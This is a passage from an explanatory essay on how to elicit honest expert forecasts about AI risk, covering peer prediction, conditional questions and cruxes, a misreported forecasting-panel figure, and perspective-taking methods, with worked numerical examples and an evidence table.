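Payments that depend on other people's answers can make people less honest. In a test of peer prediction, a method closely related to the truth serum, participants played repeatedly and soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a flat fee told the truth more often. Members of an AI camp would find it easy to coordinate because they already know roughly what number the camp is supposed to give.

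Another variant, choice-matching, creates its own camps by grouping people according to their answers to a question that nobody can check. Organisers then pay each person partly for their group's accuracy on a checkable question. A skeptic about 2100 would be paid partly for how well other skeptics predicted, say, next year's test results. This payment gives the skeptic a reason to answer honestly only if the two groups will predict those results differently. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

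### How well people predict each other

All these methods work better if people have an accurate idea of what others think. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. It asked respondents when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel things from its own point of view, and asked them to predict both groups' answers.

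The groups gave similar forecasts. When the researchers asked for the year by which the probability of conscious AI would reach 50%, the median answer was 2050 in both groups. But when predicting the median answers, both groups tended to think people expected conscious AI sooner than they actually did, except that each group estimated its own median accurately when the question asked for a year rather than a probability.

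Labels widen the gap between camps only if the camps' reputations are exaggerated. In this survey, the reputations were somewhat wrong even for two groups that hardly differed. The 2022 tournament found a similar result for a group defined by its outlook, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Neither study shows that these mistaken impressions changed anyone's own forecast.

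### A vote share reported as a probability

Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

Readers on an online forum noticed that the panelists had answered a different question. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. This is a predicted share of votes, not the probability that "rapid" will be the right description, just as an expected vote share of 55% doesn't mean a candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

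Two invented experts show how different the beliefs behind the same answer can be:

- **Expert A** is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks people will disagree about how to describe it and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid.
- **Expert B** sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to.

Both would answer 23%. The probability that most of the panel chooses "rapid" is zero for Expert A and 23% for Expert B.

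The institute corrected its report within weeks. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about a vote makes the question answerable, but the answers also depend on panelists' opinions of each other. An expert who expects rapid progress but considers the rest of the panel stubborn skeptics would predict a low share. Asking for the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes would at least produce a real probability, though it would still depend on those opinions.

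### Questions that start with "if"

Conditional questions ask for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens. Researchers can use them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind. In the 2023 project with skeptical and concerned forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "convergent" cruxes, whose answers should on average reduce the disagreement between two people.

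The best question was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. METR tests advanced AI models for such abilities. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, knowing the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between their forecasts of existential catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

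An invented example helps to explain why the figure is so small.

| | Chance that testers find the abilities | Forecast if they do | Forecast if they don't | Forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 28% | 13% | 25% |
| Optimist | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

The gap is 24 points now. It will be 25 points if testers find the abilities and 12.5 if they don't, so an outsider who thinks both results equally likely expects a gap of about 19 points. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist also think both results equally likely, and keep the same conditional forecasts. Their current forecasts would then be 20.5% and 1.75%, a gap that is already about 19 points, so on average the result wouldn't narrow it.

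A near-term crux can therefore be expected to bring two such people closer to agreement only if they disagree about the near-term event itself. Camps with similar expectations for AI over the next few years will find few useful near-term cruxes.

The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would learn to align AI, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were a weak crux for both groups.

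Conditional forecasts can also reveal when an expert's overall forecast doesn't match their reasoning. Suppose a well-known doomer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, then gives a 40% chance that AI will develop dangerous abilities, a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5%, or 13%. The expert may have said 30% because people expect that of a doomer, and answered the detailed questions more honestly because the camp has no official view on them. Poor arithmetic would produce the same mismatch, so researchers should point it out and ask which number the expert wants to change.

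Conditional questions about policy need special care. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters who think masks save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require them in a severe outbreak.

The same problem could make a supporter of AI regulation look like an opponent. Suppose an expert thinks that licensing AI developers would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% if AI turns out to be dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it doesn't. The expert thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and an 80% chance that Congress would require licences if it is, but only a 10% chance if it isn't. The expert would then forecast an 8% risk of catastrophe if Congress requires licences and a 3.6% risk if it doesn't. To learn what the expert thinks licences would achieve, researchers should ask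 about a law that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

### Arguing with yourself

Researchers can also ask experts to take another perspective before they settle on a number. In one method, called "consider the opposite", experts list reasons why their first answer could be wrong. In another, they make a second estimate from the point of view of someone who disagrees, then average the two.

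Averaging helps most when the two estimates err in opposite directions. Suppose an expert predicts that AI will use 12% of a country's electricity in 2030, and estimates 4% when imagining a critic's view. The average is 8%. If the true figure is 7%, averaging reduces the error from 5 points to 1, but if it is 15%, averaging increases the error from 3 points to 7. The method is therefore most useful to people whose camp has pulled their forecasts too far in one direction, and it reduces accuracy for those who were right to be extreme.

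Neither method appears to have been tested on AI forecasts. The closest evidence for "considering the opposite" comes from Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, where highly numerate people who weighed competing interpretations were more likely than others to accept unwelcome but correct answers. The 2023 project is a reason for caution about both methods, because its participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their forecasts moved little.

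Asking experts to "think like an AI optimist" encourages caricature and reintroduces the label. Organisers could instead ask them to imagine a colleague whose judgment they respect but whose forecast differs from their own.

### Which designs have the best support

The table ranks the designs from strongest to weakest evidence, based on how directly researchers have tested each one against group loyalty or dishonest answers.

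| Design | Evidence | What it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or an appeal for accuracy | Randomised experiments by two teams, on the American public | Cheering for one's camp, or borrowing its answer for lack of one's own |
| Telling people that honesty pays | Several experiments, mostly unrelated to forecasting | Saying what sounds good |
| Reciprocal scoring | One large randomised test, on accuracy rather than loyalty | Careless answers to questions that nobody can check |
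| Conditional questions and cruxes | One project with 22 AI forecasters and no comparison group | Headline numbers that don't match a person's reasoning |
| Taking another perspective | Indirect evidence only | Reading evidence in one's camp's favour |

The order is partly a matter of judgment, since a weak test on AI forecasters may be better evidence than a strong one on American voters. The designs with the most support can stop people from saying things they don't believe, but that is the easier problem. An expert whose camp has shaped their sincere beliefs will give the same forecast however large the reward for honesty.
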